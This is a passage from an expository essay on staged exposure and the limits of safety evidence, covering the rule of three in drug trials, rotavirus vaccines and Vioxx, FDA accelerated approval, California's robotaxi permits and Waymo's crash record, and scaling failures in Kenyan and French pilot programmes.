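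If 3,000 people take a drug without harm, the rule of three excludes, with 95% confidence, only rates of harm above 1 in 1,000. By the same rule, a trial needs about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 person in 10,000. With 3,000 people, the chance is about 26%. The same calculation applies to how far automated cars must drive to show that they are safe.

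Only people who take the drug count towards n. A trial with 3,000 patients, half of them on a placebo, excludes rates above 1 in 500. If 150 of those who took the drug were over eighty, the trial excludes only rates above 1 in 50 in that age group.

The rule gives an upper limit on a side effect's frequency, which is easy to mistake for an estimate. Regulators want companies to use the rule when stating the frequency of a side effect discovered only after approval. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, this can make a side effect look more frequent than it is. One that affects one person in a million might appear on the label as if it could affect one in a thousand, because only 3,000 people took the drug in the trials.

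A finding of no harm also depends on how thoroughly the investigators looked for it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the methods were and how long the study lasted. A trial that follows three thousand people for a month provides little evidence about harms in the second year.

It is also harder to attribute harm to a drug when the same harm occurs without it. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, calculated that if none of 1,250 patients had liver trouble, the true rate would be below 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 of these patients were expected to have liver trouble even without the drug. Counting cases would not have shown whether the painkiller was to blame, so the study added a comparison group of similar size who did not take it.

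### RotaShield and its successors

Both difficulties arose with RotaShield, the first licensed vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children. *The dichotomy of pathogens and allergens in vaccination approaches* estimates that the virus was killing between 352,000 and 592,000 people a year, mostly in poor countries. The FDA approved the vaccine on 31 August 1998, and official advisers recommended it for all American infants.

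A few infants vaccinated in the RotaShield trials had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. The number was too small to be statistically significant, and the trials were not designed to assess this risk, but officials still took it seriously. *Rotavirus vaccination and intussusception* describes how the package insert listed it as a possible side effect and the national system for reporting vaccine injuries added a search term for it. Within a year the system held 15 reports, and the authorities suspended vaccination. The manufacturer, Wyeth, withdrew the vaccine in October 1999, when there were about a hundred confirmed cases.

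Later studies estimated the risk at roughly one to two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. Most new vaccines are tested in 5,000 to 10,000 people before licensing. At the lower rate, a trial that gave RotaShield to 10,000 infants would have had about a 63% chance of producing at least one extra case. That case would have looked the same as those that occur without any vaccine, which affect between 18 and 56 of every 100,000 American infants in their first year.

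Merck was then developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and needed to show that it did not carry the same risk. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the four-year trial, which enrolled about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites in 11 countries. About 35,000 received the vaccine, slightly more than the rule of three requires for a harm of 1 in 10,000, and the rest received a placebo. Staff contacted every family 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose and lost track of fewer than one infant in a thousand.

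A committee that did not know which infants had received the vaccine checked each suspected case. An independent safety board then learned which group the infant was in and plotted the case on a chart. The protocol had set in advance the point at which the board should consider stopping the trial. If the vaccine were harmless, each case would be equally likely to fall in either group. Six cases among vaccinated infants and none in the placebo group would have reached that point, because the chance of all six falling in the vaccine group would be 1 in 64 if the vaccine were harmless.

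To succeed, the trial had to show with 95% confidence that the vaccine did not multiply the risk by more than ten. This standard was stricter than it sounds. The planners expected only about eight cases in the first 60,000 infants, and with eight cases, no more than four could be in the vaccine group. The results from the first 60,000 infants did not meet the standard, so Merck enrolled another 10,000.

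Merck's statisticians had simulated the design beforehand. In these simulations, the board had a 6% chance of mistakenly stopping the trial if the vaccine was harmless, and an 85 to 91% chance of stopping it early if the vaccine was as dangerous as RotaShield.

The cases were evenly spread. A second vaccine, Rotarix, passed a trial of similar design, and *Evaluation of the Intussusception Risk after Pentavalent Rotavirus Vaccination in Finnish Infants* confirms that each trial had more than 60,000 infants. Yet both vaccines seem to carry a small risk of intussusception in some countries. *Childhood Intussusception* puts it at one or two extra cases per 100,000 infants, and *Assessment of risk of intussusception after pilot rollout of rotavirus vaccine* cites estimates of up to six. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, researchers would need to vaccinate about 300,000 infants for a 95% chance of at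 least one extra case. No trial before licensing is likely to be that large, so researchers could detect these harms only once the vaccines were in general use.

Even the first follow-up studies were too small. Heyse and colleagues, most of whom worked for Merck, wrote in 2008 that the data so far confirmed the absence of a link. The larger of the two studies they described included about 90,000 children, so by the rule of three it could not rule out a risk below 1 in 30,000.

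India took a different course with its own vaccine, ROTAVAC, licensed in 2014. The trials had been too small to assess the risk of intussusception, so researchers monitored for it during the first rollout in three states, which partly served the purpose of a larger trial. They found no increase.

This caution delayed protection against rotavirus. *Rotavirus Vaccines* reports eight more years of research before new vaccines were licensed. In countries where rotavirus often killed, a child was much more likely to die of the infection than to suffer a blocked bowel from RotaShield. Withdrawal was reasonable in the United States, where few children died of rotavirus, but it left poorer countries without a vaccine whose benefits there would probably have far outweighed its harms.

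### Vioxx

The painkiller Vioxx harmed patients much more often than RotaShield did, yet it stayed on sale for five years. Merck introduced it in 1999, mainly for arthritis. In a trial of about 8,000 patients published the following year, those on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen, an older painkiller. But no group took a placebo, so researchers could not tell from the trial whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them. Merck favoured the second explanation.

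A trial designed for another purpose confirmed that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck gave the drug or a placebo to about 2,600 people for up to three years to test whether it prevented growths in the bowel. Forty-six people on Vioxx had a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event, compared with 26 on the placebo, and the difference appeared only after about 18 months. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after tens of millions of people had taken it.

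In that trial Vioxx harmed roughly one extra person in 65, about 150 times RotaShield's rate. A harm this frequent shows up in a few hundred people if they take the drug for long enough, so the rule of three did not prevent its detection. The harm was hard to recognize because heart attacks are common. A doctor whose 65-year-old patient has one after a year on a painkiller has no particular reason to suspect the drug, whereas a doctor who sees a blocked bowel in a baby vaccinated last week may well suspect the vaccine.

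Monitoring after approval is therefore good at finding unusual illnesses that follow soon after a dose, and sometimes rare ones that appear later. In 2026, for instance, the FDA warned of a rare eye condition in people who take GLP-1 drugs, which treat diabetes and obesity (RAPS's *This Week*). Monitoring is poor at finding an increase in something common. A long trial with a placebo group and 2,600 people gave better evidence of such an increase than tens of millions of customers did. A failed monsoon during a geoengineering programme would be more like a heart attack than a blocked bowel, because monsoons also fail without geoengineering.

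### Accelerated approval

Ordinary approval separates trial from deployment fairly clearly. Accelerated approval, which the FDA introduced in 1992 during the AIDS crisis, lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition while the evidence is incomplete. The company must show an effect on a surrogate endpoint, such as tumour shrinkage, that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better.

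Accelerated approval can work very well. *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026) cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs gained 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 years of life, an average of about three and a half months each. Of the 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021, half became full approvals, after a median of 3.2 years.

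Accelerated approval is almost the reverse of a de facto deployment, because the drug is openly on sale while researchers are still testing whether it benefits patients. One patient may take the drug in the confirmatory trial while another takes it on an ordinary prescription. A safety board monitors the trial and can recommend stopping it, but Kaltenboeck and colleagues point out that the patient outside the trial has no such protection.

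Deployment also makes the trial harder to complete. Patients who can get a drug from their own doctor have little reason to join a study that may give them a placebo, and Friends of Cancer Research's *30 Years of Accelerated Approval* reports that recruitment often becomes difficult once a drug is on sale. In 2022 government inspectors found that 35 of the 104 drugs with unfinished confirmatory trials had trials that were behind schedule.

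Congress changed the law that year so that the FDA can require the confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, and companies must report progress about every 180 days. In some cases the FDA may want enrolment to be complete first, though it may make exceptions for rare diseases, according to Akin Gump's *FDA Announces Draft Guidance on Accelerated Approval*. Among cancer drugs, full approval took an average of three years if the trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval and 4.9 years if it began after accelerated approval (Citeline's *Accelerated Approvals Convert Much Faster If Confirmatory Trial Already Underway*). Part of that gap exists simply because the first group of trials started earlier, but the requirement still seems sound because patients need the results sooner.

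In January 2026, 24 confirmatory requirements were still overdue, according to Dardouri and DiStefano's *The Scale of Prolonged Uncertainty*. Half were less than about five months late, but seven were more than a year late, including one that was 59 months late. For treatments other than drugs for infections, the number of eligible Americans ranged from about 334 to as many as 36,500. The paper and the inspectors used different methods, so comparing their counts is not enough to show that the law has worked.

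When a confirmatory trial fails, the FDA or the company has to withdraw a drug that patients are already taking. The FDA withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and has withdrawn 25 since, mostly with the company's agreement. Companies have contested withdrawal only three times. Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, stayed on sale for 30 months after the FDA proposed to remove it. Under the new law, the FDA removed Pepaxto, a cancer drug, in seven months.

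Ambiguous results are harder to act on. The FDA gave Ocaliva, a drug for a liver disease, accelerated approval in 2016. Its confirmatory trials failed in 2024 and an advisory committee voted against full approval, but the FDA left it on sale while it considered other data. After finding more safety problems, the FDA asked the company to withdraw the drug. The company did so in 2025, by which time patients had been taking it for nine years without confirmation of its benefit.

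Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, cannot be stopped the way a pill can, because a patient receives it once and the new gene stays. In its confirmatory trial, treated children gained 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale and those on placebo gained 1.9, a difference that chance could explain. The FDA nevertheless gave it full approval for children who could walk and extended accelerated approval to those who could not. Several patients then died of liver failure, and the FDA demanded a halt to shipments. After parents protested, the agency let treatment resume for patients who could walk. Some of the strongest resistance to withdrawal came from the families at risk, which shows that lock-in can come from patients' families as well as from companies protecting an investment.

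### The evidence rules in 2026

American law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works, and the FDA long took this to mean two good trials. Since 1997 Congress has explicitly allowed one trial with confirmatory evidence from elsewhere. In a journal article in early 2026, the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and his deputy Vinay Prasad made one study the "default position" (*FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals*, The Independent, 2026).

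It is unclear how much of this still applies. Makary and Prasad had both left by the end of May. In June the FDA published a revised draft of its guidance that explains how a company can rely on one trial with confirmatory evidence, but does not explicitly make that the default (Mondaq's *FDA Emphasizes Totality-of-the-evidence Approach In Revised “substantial Evidence” Draft Guidance*). In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, wrote that two other articles by Makary and Prasad were not FDA policy. BioSpace's *FDA disavows Makary, Prasad’s papers as lawmaker blasts ‘shoot-from-the-hip’ policymaking* does not mention a similar statement about the one-trial article.

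Practice had changed well before the announcement. Kaplan (2026) found in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* that from 2017 onwards, new drugs were most often backed by one study.

Under the usual statistical test, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing a single trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two. Confirmatory evidence can replace some of the assurance lost by dropping the second trial, but fewer people will have taken the drug before approval. If the number halves, the lowest rate of harm that the trials can rule out doubles, and laboratory evidence that the drug works does not lower it.

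Some diseases are too rare for large trials. Fewer than 150 Americans have Barth syndrome, a genetic disorder that weakens the heart, and in 2025 the FDA gave accelerated approval to a drug for it. Even if all of them took the drug unharmed, by the rule of three it could still have a harm that affects 1 in 50 patients. Full deployment would reach only about as many people as a phase 2 trial, so the FDA can either accept weaker evidence or leave the patients without treatment. In October 2026 it announced a framework for rare diseases that would match its demands to the evidence that small groups of patients can realistically provide (BioSpace's *FDA's latest rare disease framework seeks to prioritize consistency in flexibility*).

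### What staged exposure needs

The RotaTeq trial worked partly because people outside Merck judged the results. Merck proposed the safety criteria, an outside committee approved them before the trial began, an independent board monitored the cases, and the FDA decided whether to license the vaccine. Nobody with money at stake could change the criteria after seeing the data. Governments could set up similar bodies for solar geoengineering, and AI companies could do the same for new models that they first release to a few users. Keeping the bodies separate would be harder if a government both ran the programme and regulated it.

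Drug trials also depend on the risk staying with the person who takes the drug. A shared atmosphere doesn't confine risk in this way, and a shared market does so only weakly. If one bank offers a risky new mortgage to a hundred buyers, the buyers and the bank bear most of the risk, but if every bank offers it, house prices may rise and then crash, harming people who never borrowed.

Researchers also could not measure the mortgage's effects by comparing borrowers with their neighbours, because the neighbours' houses would have lost value too. They might compare separate towns, as long as little money and few people moved between them. Scientists studying atmospheric injections have no second Earth to leave untreated. They can compare years with and without injections, or compare the real climate with a model, but the Vioxx case shows how long a harm can go unnoticed when the comparison is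 poor.

Even in medicine, some products can be withdrawn more fully than others. The FDA could end the use of Pepaxto in months, but it could not remove Elevidys, a gene therapy, from a child who had already received it. An operator who had been masking a degree of warming with stratospheric particles could not safely stop immediately, because the masked warming would return quickly, an effect called termination shock. Banks could stop selling a type of mortgage at once, but the loans they had already made might run for thirty years.

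## Automated vehicles on public roads

Unlike most drugs, an automated car endangers people who never agreed to take part, such as pedestrians, cyclists and other drivers, from its first mile on a public street. Automated cars are otherwise well suited to staged exposure, because a company can count them, follow each one through its sensors and park them all within hours.

### California's ladder of permits

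Two state agencies regulate automated cars in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may run them on public roads, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether it may carry passengers and charge fares.

| Step | In the driver's seat | Riders | Other road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety driver | A trained person who can take over at once | Staff, or members of the public who ride free | Share the road with the cars, with the safety driver as a backup |
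| Testing without a driver | Nobody, though remote staff can help | Staff, or members of the public who ride free | Lose the backup |
| Deployment | Nobody, if the permit is for driverless cars | Members of the public, if the CPUC agrees | Usually meet more of the cars |
| Charging fares | The same as in deployment | Become paying customers | See the fleet grow if the business does well |

The California DMV adopted its current rules in April 2026. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to test its cars in controlled conditions first and to show that it can pay $5 million in damages. The company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. For ordinary cars, it must complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver before it can apply to test without one. California DMV's *Article 3.8.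 Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 test miles without a safety driver before driverless deployment. The agency can also limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or weather conditions when public safety requires it, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

Companies need separate permission to charge for rides. CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs* describes two pilot programmes from 2018, in which rides must be free, and two deployment programmes from 2020, in which companies may charge. Each requires the matching DMV permit. CPUC (2022) announced the first permits to charge, for Waymo (a sister company of Google) and Cruise (then owned by General Motors), both of which still had to keep a safety driver in the car. In August 2026 the commission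 let Waymo expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and enter Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

The largest change for a rider is from volunteer on a free trip to ordinary customer, but that change doesn't affect the risk to a cyclist in the next lane. The cyclist's risk from any one car changes most when it no longer has a safety driver. After that, the cyclist's total risk depends on how many automated cars are on the road and how well they drive.

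Other road users have little say at any step. Before driverless testing, a company must send local authorities a written notice listing the roads, hours and number of cars, but it doesn't need their permission. KQED's *California Lawmakers and Drivers Pressure Regulators to Reign In Autonomous Vehicles* reports that ride-hail workers and local officials want the CPUC to hand control to local leaders. So far the state has mainly added duties for companies. Since July 2026, police have been able to notify a company when one of its cars seems to break a traffic law, and the company must respond within 72 hours, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. From 2028, local authorities may impose fines of up to $10,000 when a car blocks emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

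The California DMV defines testing as a company's own people operating the cars to assess, demonstrate and validate the system. Deployment is any operation outside an authorised testing programme. The DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) had used "deployment" for operation by members of the public, so the definition has changed from who operates the cars to which permit covers them.

Purpose is the weakest of the four usual criteria on its own, because a company can keep validating a system for as long as it likes. DMV testing permits last two years, and companies can renew them. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal that the commission could vote on as early as 8 October 2026, notes that pilots often outlast the 24 months for which staff can exempt them from certain rules. The ban on fares probably does more than the definition to keep a test from becoming a business, because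 a company that wants revenue has to apply for the next permit.

### 275 million miles

A test of 50,000 miles can show that a car drives badly, but it provides almost no evidence of how often the car would cause deaths. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. At that rate, the chance of a death in 50,000 miles is about 1 in 1,800.

In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how many miles would be enough. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, use the reasoning behind the rule of three, with miles in place of patients. If R is the probability that a car gets through any one mile without a death, and a fleet completes n miles without a death, the confidence C that its cars are at least that reliable is

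C = 1 − Rⁿ, which gives n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

To match human drivers, an automated vehicle's probability of driving a mile without a fatality, R, must be 1 − 0.0000000109. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence (C = 0.95) takes ln(1 − C) / ln(R) miles without a fatality. That is about −2.996 / −0.0000000109, or 275 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would cover 21.9 million miles a year and take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

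The same formula gives much shorter distances for more common events:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 65 days |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 26 days |

These are minimum distances, because they assume a perfect record. One death raises the 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two raise it to about 580 million. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that measuring a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die. By their method, it would take about 5 billion miles to show that cars with a fifth fewer deaths per mile than human drivers are safer, and the test would still fail to detect the difference about half the time.

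No company could drive that far before opening for business. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warned that it might be impossible to measure safety accurately until many of the cars were on the road. Ten thousand cars could cover 275 million miles in about 46 days, but a fleet that size is a commercial service, and somebody has to pay for it. Deployment therefore produces the evidence that people would want before allowing it.

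The difficulty is much smaller for injuries and crashes, which a large test fleet could measure. A regulator could measure these instead of deaths, much as the FDA accepts tumour shrinkage in place of survival when it grants accelerated approval. The substitute would mislead if automated cars had few minor crashes but an occasional terrible one.

There is also an argument for deploying automated vehicles before they are proven safe. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) presents a model for studying policies that accept small risks in the short term for larger gains in safety later. If the cars improve as they drive, waiting for certainty could lead to more deaths than it prevents. But that improvement is not guaranteed, and some of the people who bear the early risk are pedestrians who will never ride in the cars.

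### Uber in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. Uber accurately called the drive a test, since the car was following a set route to gather data and carried no passenger. Federal investigators found that the car's safety driver had been looking at her phone.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, and with each change it discarded her earlier movements and predicted her path again. Its designers had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a crossing. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking for when the car was driving itself, and some months before the crash it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one.

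In practice, the test's only safeguard was one person's attention, and people are bad at staying attentive through hours of uneventful driving. Uber had refused to apply for a testing permit in California, arguing that a car with a person watching it was not autonomous. After the state revoked the cars' registrations in December 2016, Uber moved cars to Arizona. Under California's current rules, having someone monitor a car does not change whether it counts as an autonomous test vehicle.

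### Cruise in San Francisco

In August 2023 the CPUC let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. By then Cruise's service was legally a deployment. A week later the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, after one of its cars collided with a fire engine.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Cruise was selling rides while still learning how its cars behaved after a collision, so its commercial service was in practice also a test on its customers and everyone near them.

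On 24 October, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, which returned the company to the first step, testing with a safety driver. The decision depended on evidence that Cruise controlled, and the DMV said the company had not initially shown it the footage of the dragging. Cruise disputed this but later admitted giving federal regulators a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

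### Tesla's customers and its robotaxis

Tesla used its customers as test drivers. In October 2020 it released Full Self-Driving Beta, unfinished driving software, to a small group of owners. By the end of 2022 about 400,000 people in the United States and Canada could use it, nearly everyone there who had bought the option.

Software companies call a version "beta" while they are still testing it. Tesla, however, told regulators that its beta driving software was Level 2 on the six-level scale set by SAE International, an engineering body. A person must constantly supervise a Level 2 system. California's testing rules apply only from Level 3 upwards, so Tesla needed neither a testing permit nor trained test drivers.

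This was in effect a deployment, because customers paid as much as $15,000 and used the software for everyday journeys with no end date. Tesla learned from their driving, and in February 2023 it recalled the software in about 363,000 cars, partly because the software could drive straight on from a turn-only lane. But testing only with trained staff would have exposed far fewer people to that fault.

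In June 2025, Tesla opened what it called a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, with a fare of $4.20. At first, a small number of cars carried invited riders in part of the city, with a Tesla employee in the front passenger seat. In practice, this was a small trial with paying passengers. Texas did not require a permit at the time. California would not have allowed Tesla to charge a fare in a test of autonomous cars.

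Tesla also offers rides in the Bay Area under the robotaxi name. According to ABC7 News' *Tesla's Bay Area Robotaxi launch*, the CPUC said the company had a charter permit for cars with human drivers and had not applied for an autonomous one. EVXL's *Tesla's California "Robotaxi" Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026) reports that Tesla therefore does not have to give the commission data on trips, mileage and stoppages, as Waymo must. It also describes a February 2026 filing in which Tesla acknowledged using human drivers in the car and a Level 2 system in both places.

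The DMV's 2026 rules may narrow this gap. They define a car as autonomous if it is "capable or designed with the goal" of driving at Level 3 or above. When the agency classifies a system, it can consult demonstrations, other regulators' reports and the press. It is unclear whether the definition covers a Level 2 system that its maker hopes will one day drive on its own.

### Waymo's record

Waymo has the longest record of driving without anyone at the wheel. By its own count, its cars had covered 127 million miles this way by the end of September 2025. It reported about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. In an earlier peer-reviewed study of the first 56.7 million miles, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Waymo researchers found 85% fewer such crashes and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

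The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied liability claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's vehicles. They found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo was helping to evaluate its own vehicles, although an insurer has its own reasons to count claims correctly.

Independent research is scarcer and harder to interpret. Mohamed Abdel-Aty and Shengxuan Ding of the University of Central Florida compared crashes of automated and human-driven vehicles in *Nature Communications* in 2024. Automated vehicles had lower odds of a crash in most conditions, but their odds were about five times as high at dawn or dusk and twice as high when turning. The study combined several companies' vehicles and used crash reports rather than miles driven, so it does not give a crash rate and does not contradict Waymo's figures. American companies must report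 crashes of automated cars to the federal government, so outsiders can partly check Waymo's figures, but they rely on Waymo for much of the mileage data.

The reductions in injuries were large enough to be convincing, but the record did not show whether Waymo's cars caused fewer deaths than human drivers. By September 2025 at least two people had died in crashes involving Waymo's cars. In San Francisco a speeding driver ran into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car. In Tempe a motorcyclist hit a Waymo car from behind, and another vehicle then struck him. Neither death appears to have been Waymo's fault, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which one of the drivers was blameless, so a fair comparison can't simply leave these deaths out.

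Two deaths in 127 million miles is a rate of about 1.6 per 100 million miles, with a 95% confidence range of roughly 0.2 to 5.7. The American rate in 2024, about 1.2, is well inside that range. The comparison is slightly biased against Waymo, because the national rate counts a death once even if several vehicles were involved. But even with no deaths, 127 million miles would have been enough to exclude only rates above 2.4, twice the human rate.

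The fleet drove about 31 million miles in the third quarter of 2025. At that pace it would reach 275 million miles around the end of 2026, but it has been expanding, so it may have reached that total already. Because there are two deaths to count, however, the fleet needs about 580 million miles.

### One fault in every car

Cars that run the same software are a clear case of correlated exposure because they share its faults, while human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately. In December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an odd angle. A few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup, because its software had mispredicted the pickup's movement in the same way. Waymo recalled the software in all 444 of its cars. In American law, a recall means that a manufacturer formally corrects a safety defect, which for software usually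 involves sending an update over the air.

A larger recall followed in December 2025, after Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin had recorded about 20 cases, some after Waymo sent out an update meant to fix the problem. The recall covered about 3,000 cars. Because the cars shared software, a failure in one was a reason to suspect the rest, which would not be true of a mistake by one human driver.

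The shared software also lets a company correct thousands of cars far sooner than anyone could retrain thousands of drivers. But an update can introduce a new fault in every car at once. A careful company would send the update to a few cars first, as doctors now give a new drug to one volunteer before the others. If thirty cars each drive 200 miles a day for a week on the new version, they cover 42,000 miles. By the rule of three, a week without trouble excludes only faults that occur more often than about once in 14,000 miles.

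Software updates also weaken the evidence from mileage. Kalra and Paddock's formula assumes that the risk per mile stays the same, but a company changes the software many times in 275 million miles. Miles driven by an old version are evidence about the new one only to the extent that the two drive alike.

Some shared failures appear only when the fleet is large. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation. So many cars sent requests that day that the staff fell behind, cars stood still in the streets, and Waymo suspended the service. A test fleet of ten cars would probably have had no trouble in the same power cut. The DMV's new rules require staff to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, which would be hardest to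 do during an outage like this one.

### What simulators can replace

A simulator lets engineers repeat a dangerous situation thousands of times without hurting anyone, and rerun every past crash on new software before they release it. Simulation would have been a good way to find the fault in Uber's software, because an engineer would only have had to put a virtual pedestrian in the middle of the road.

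In 2021 Waymo researchers reconstructed 72 fatal crashes around Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers in each with their own software. When the software replaced the driver who had started the crash, it avoided the crash every time. This is good evidence that the software does not repeat the errors that led to those deaths. The study can't reveal errors that only a computer would make, because human drivers started all the crashes in the set.

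Simulation can also reduce the number of test miles needed. Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues trained simulated traffic to create dangerous situations far more often than real traffic does. They reported in *Nature* in 2023 that this made testing between 1,000 and 100,000 times faster. A 1,000-fold speedup would reduce 275 million miles to 275,000.

But to turn simulation results into a real crash rate, engineers must know how often each situation occurs, and they learn that from real roads. The simulator must also include the situation. Engineers at Cruise could have found their fault this way only if somebody had thought to simulate another vehicle throwing a person under the car. Simulating how people's behavior will change once the cars are everywhere is even harder. Pedestrians may start walking out in front of driverless cars once they learn that the cars always stop, but they can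 learn this only where there are enough cars to encounter every day.

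## Pilot programmes that fail to scale or never end

Governments often run a pilot programme first, a small version of a policy meant to show whether the full one is worthwhile. A pilot can mislead them by succeeding where the full programme would fail. For example, people may change their behaviour when a government extends the policy from a few towns to a whole country. A pilot can also stop being a trial if it continues for years regardless of what anyone learns from it.

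### Why a good pilot may not scale

One common reason pilots fail to scale is the choice of sites. Organisers like to work where they have an office and where local managers are keen, and such places may get better results than the rest of the country would. Another reason is the difficulty of finding enough good staff. A programme that needs fifty teachers can choose fifty good ones, but one that needs 25,000 has to take most of the people who apply. A programme may also affect people outside it. If a charity coaches ten applicants for a job and one of them gets it, the charity can report a success, although somebody else would otherwise have had the job.

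Organisers can avoid unrepresentative sites by choosing sites at random from the whole country. Shortages of jobs or good staff that appear only at full scale are harder to detect, because a small pilot doesn't use up enough of either to cause them.

### Contract teachers in Kenya

In several poor countries, charities and researchers have tested hiring extra teachers on short contracts. These teachers earn less than permanent ones and can lose their jobs if they teach badly, and in several trials their pupils learned more. In 2009 the Kenyan government announced a national programme of this kind. Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) built a trial into the programme's pilot phase, which they describe in *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya*.

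The trial covered 192 state primary schools in 14 districts, divided by lot into three groups of 64. One group got money for a contract teacher through the government, one got it through the charity World Vision, and one got nothing. The contracts were identical. After about 17 months, test scores in the schools funded through World Vision were about 0.18 standard deviations higher than in the schools without a contract teacher, a gain that would move an average pupil past about seven in every hundred others. The gain in the schools funded through the government was about 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

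This contrast appears only after Bold and colleagues adjust for the higher starting scores in the government's schools. Before the adjustment, the gains were 0.15 and 0.12, and neither was statistically significant. The adjustment seems reasonable, because they found no sign that anyone had tampered with the lottery. Still, the difference between the two groups is only moderately strong evidence that the government did worse.

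The government's teachers were not obviously less qualified than the charity's, and the government kept the post filled in almost as many schools. But it paid its teachers later, and pupils learned less where pay was late. Bold and colleagues suspect that the politics of the national programme also contributed. When the ministry set out to hire 18,000 contract teachers, the teachers' union demanded permanent jobs for them. A teacher who expects a permanent job has less reason to worry about a bad report. The union's demand did not cover the teachers in the trial, but those the government employed seem to have expected permanent jobs too.

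The policy failed when the government ran it, but the number of schools cannot explain the failure, because the government used no more trial schools than the charity World Vision did. The difference was the employer, and a national programme could hardly have kept World Vision in that role, because it worked in only a small fraction of Kenyan districts.

The trial also tested different forms of the contract. Scores rose most, by about 0.4 standard deviations, where teachers received the higher of two salaries and the school's management committee had been trained to supervise them. Only 16 schools had this combination, so the figure is uncertain. The government left the most effective versions out of its national programme.

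### Job-placement help in France

In 2007 the French labour ministry began paying private agencies to help young graduates who had been out of work for at least six months. An agency received up to €2,100 for each person, most of it only if the person found a job and kept it. Most earlier studies of such schemes had found that the schemes worked, but those studies had compared people who got help with people who did not, often in the same town and competing for the same jobs.

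Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, used two lotteries to get round this. They divided the trial region into 235 local labour markets and drew lots to decide whether agencies would offer help to none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the eligible job seekers in each. Where agencies would help only some job seekers, a second draw decided which ones.

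Eight months after being offered help finding work, unemployed young graduates in France were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those in the same job markets who received no offer. An ordinary trial would have reported this difference as the programme's effect. But those without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than similar people in markets with no programme. Most of the apparent gain therefore came at the expense of competing job seekers, and the offer itself raised a person's chances by only about 0.4 points. After twelve months, even the advantage over others in the same market had disappeared, according to J-PAL's *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France*.

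The evidence for displacement is suggestive but not conclusive. If nobody had been displaced, a loss of at least 2.1 points would still occur by chance 5% to 10% of the time. Displacement should also have made the loss grow with the share of people offered help. It did not clearly do so, though the trial may have been too small to show this. However, the losses were largest where jobs were scarce, which is where economic theory predicts the most displacement, and J-PAL puts them at 7.7 points in the most competitive markets.

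### Smaller classes in California

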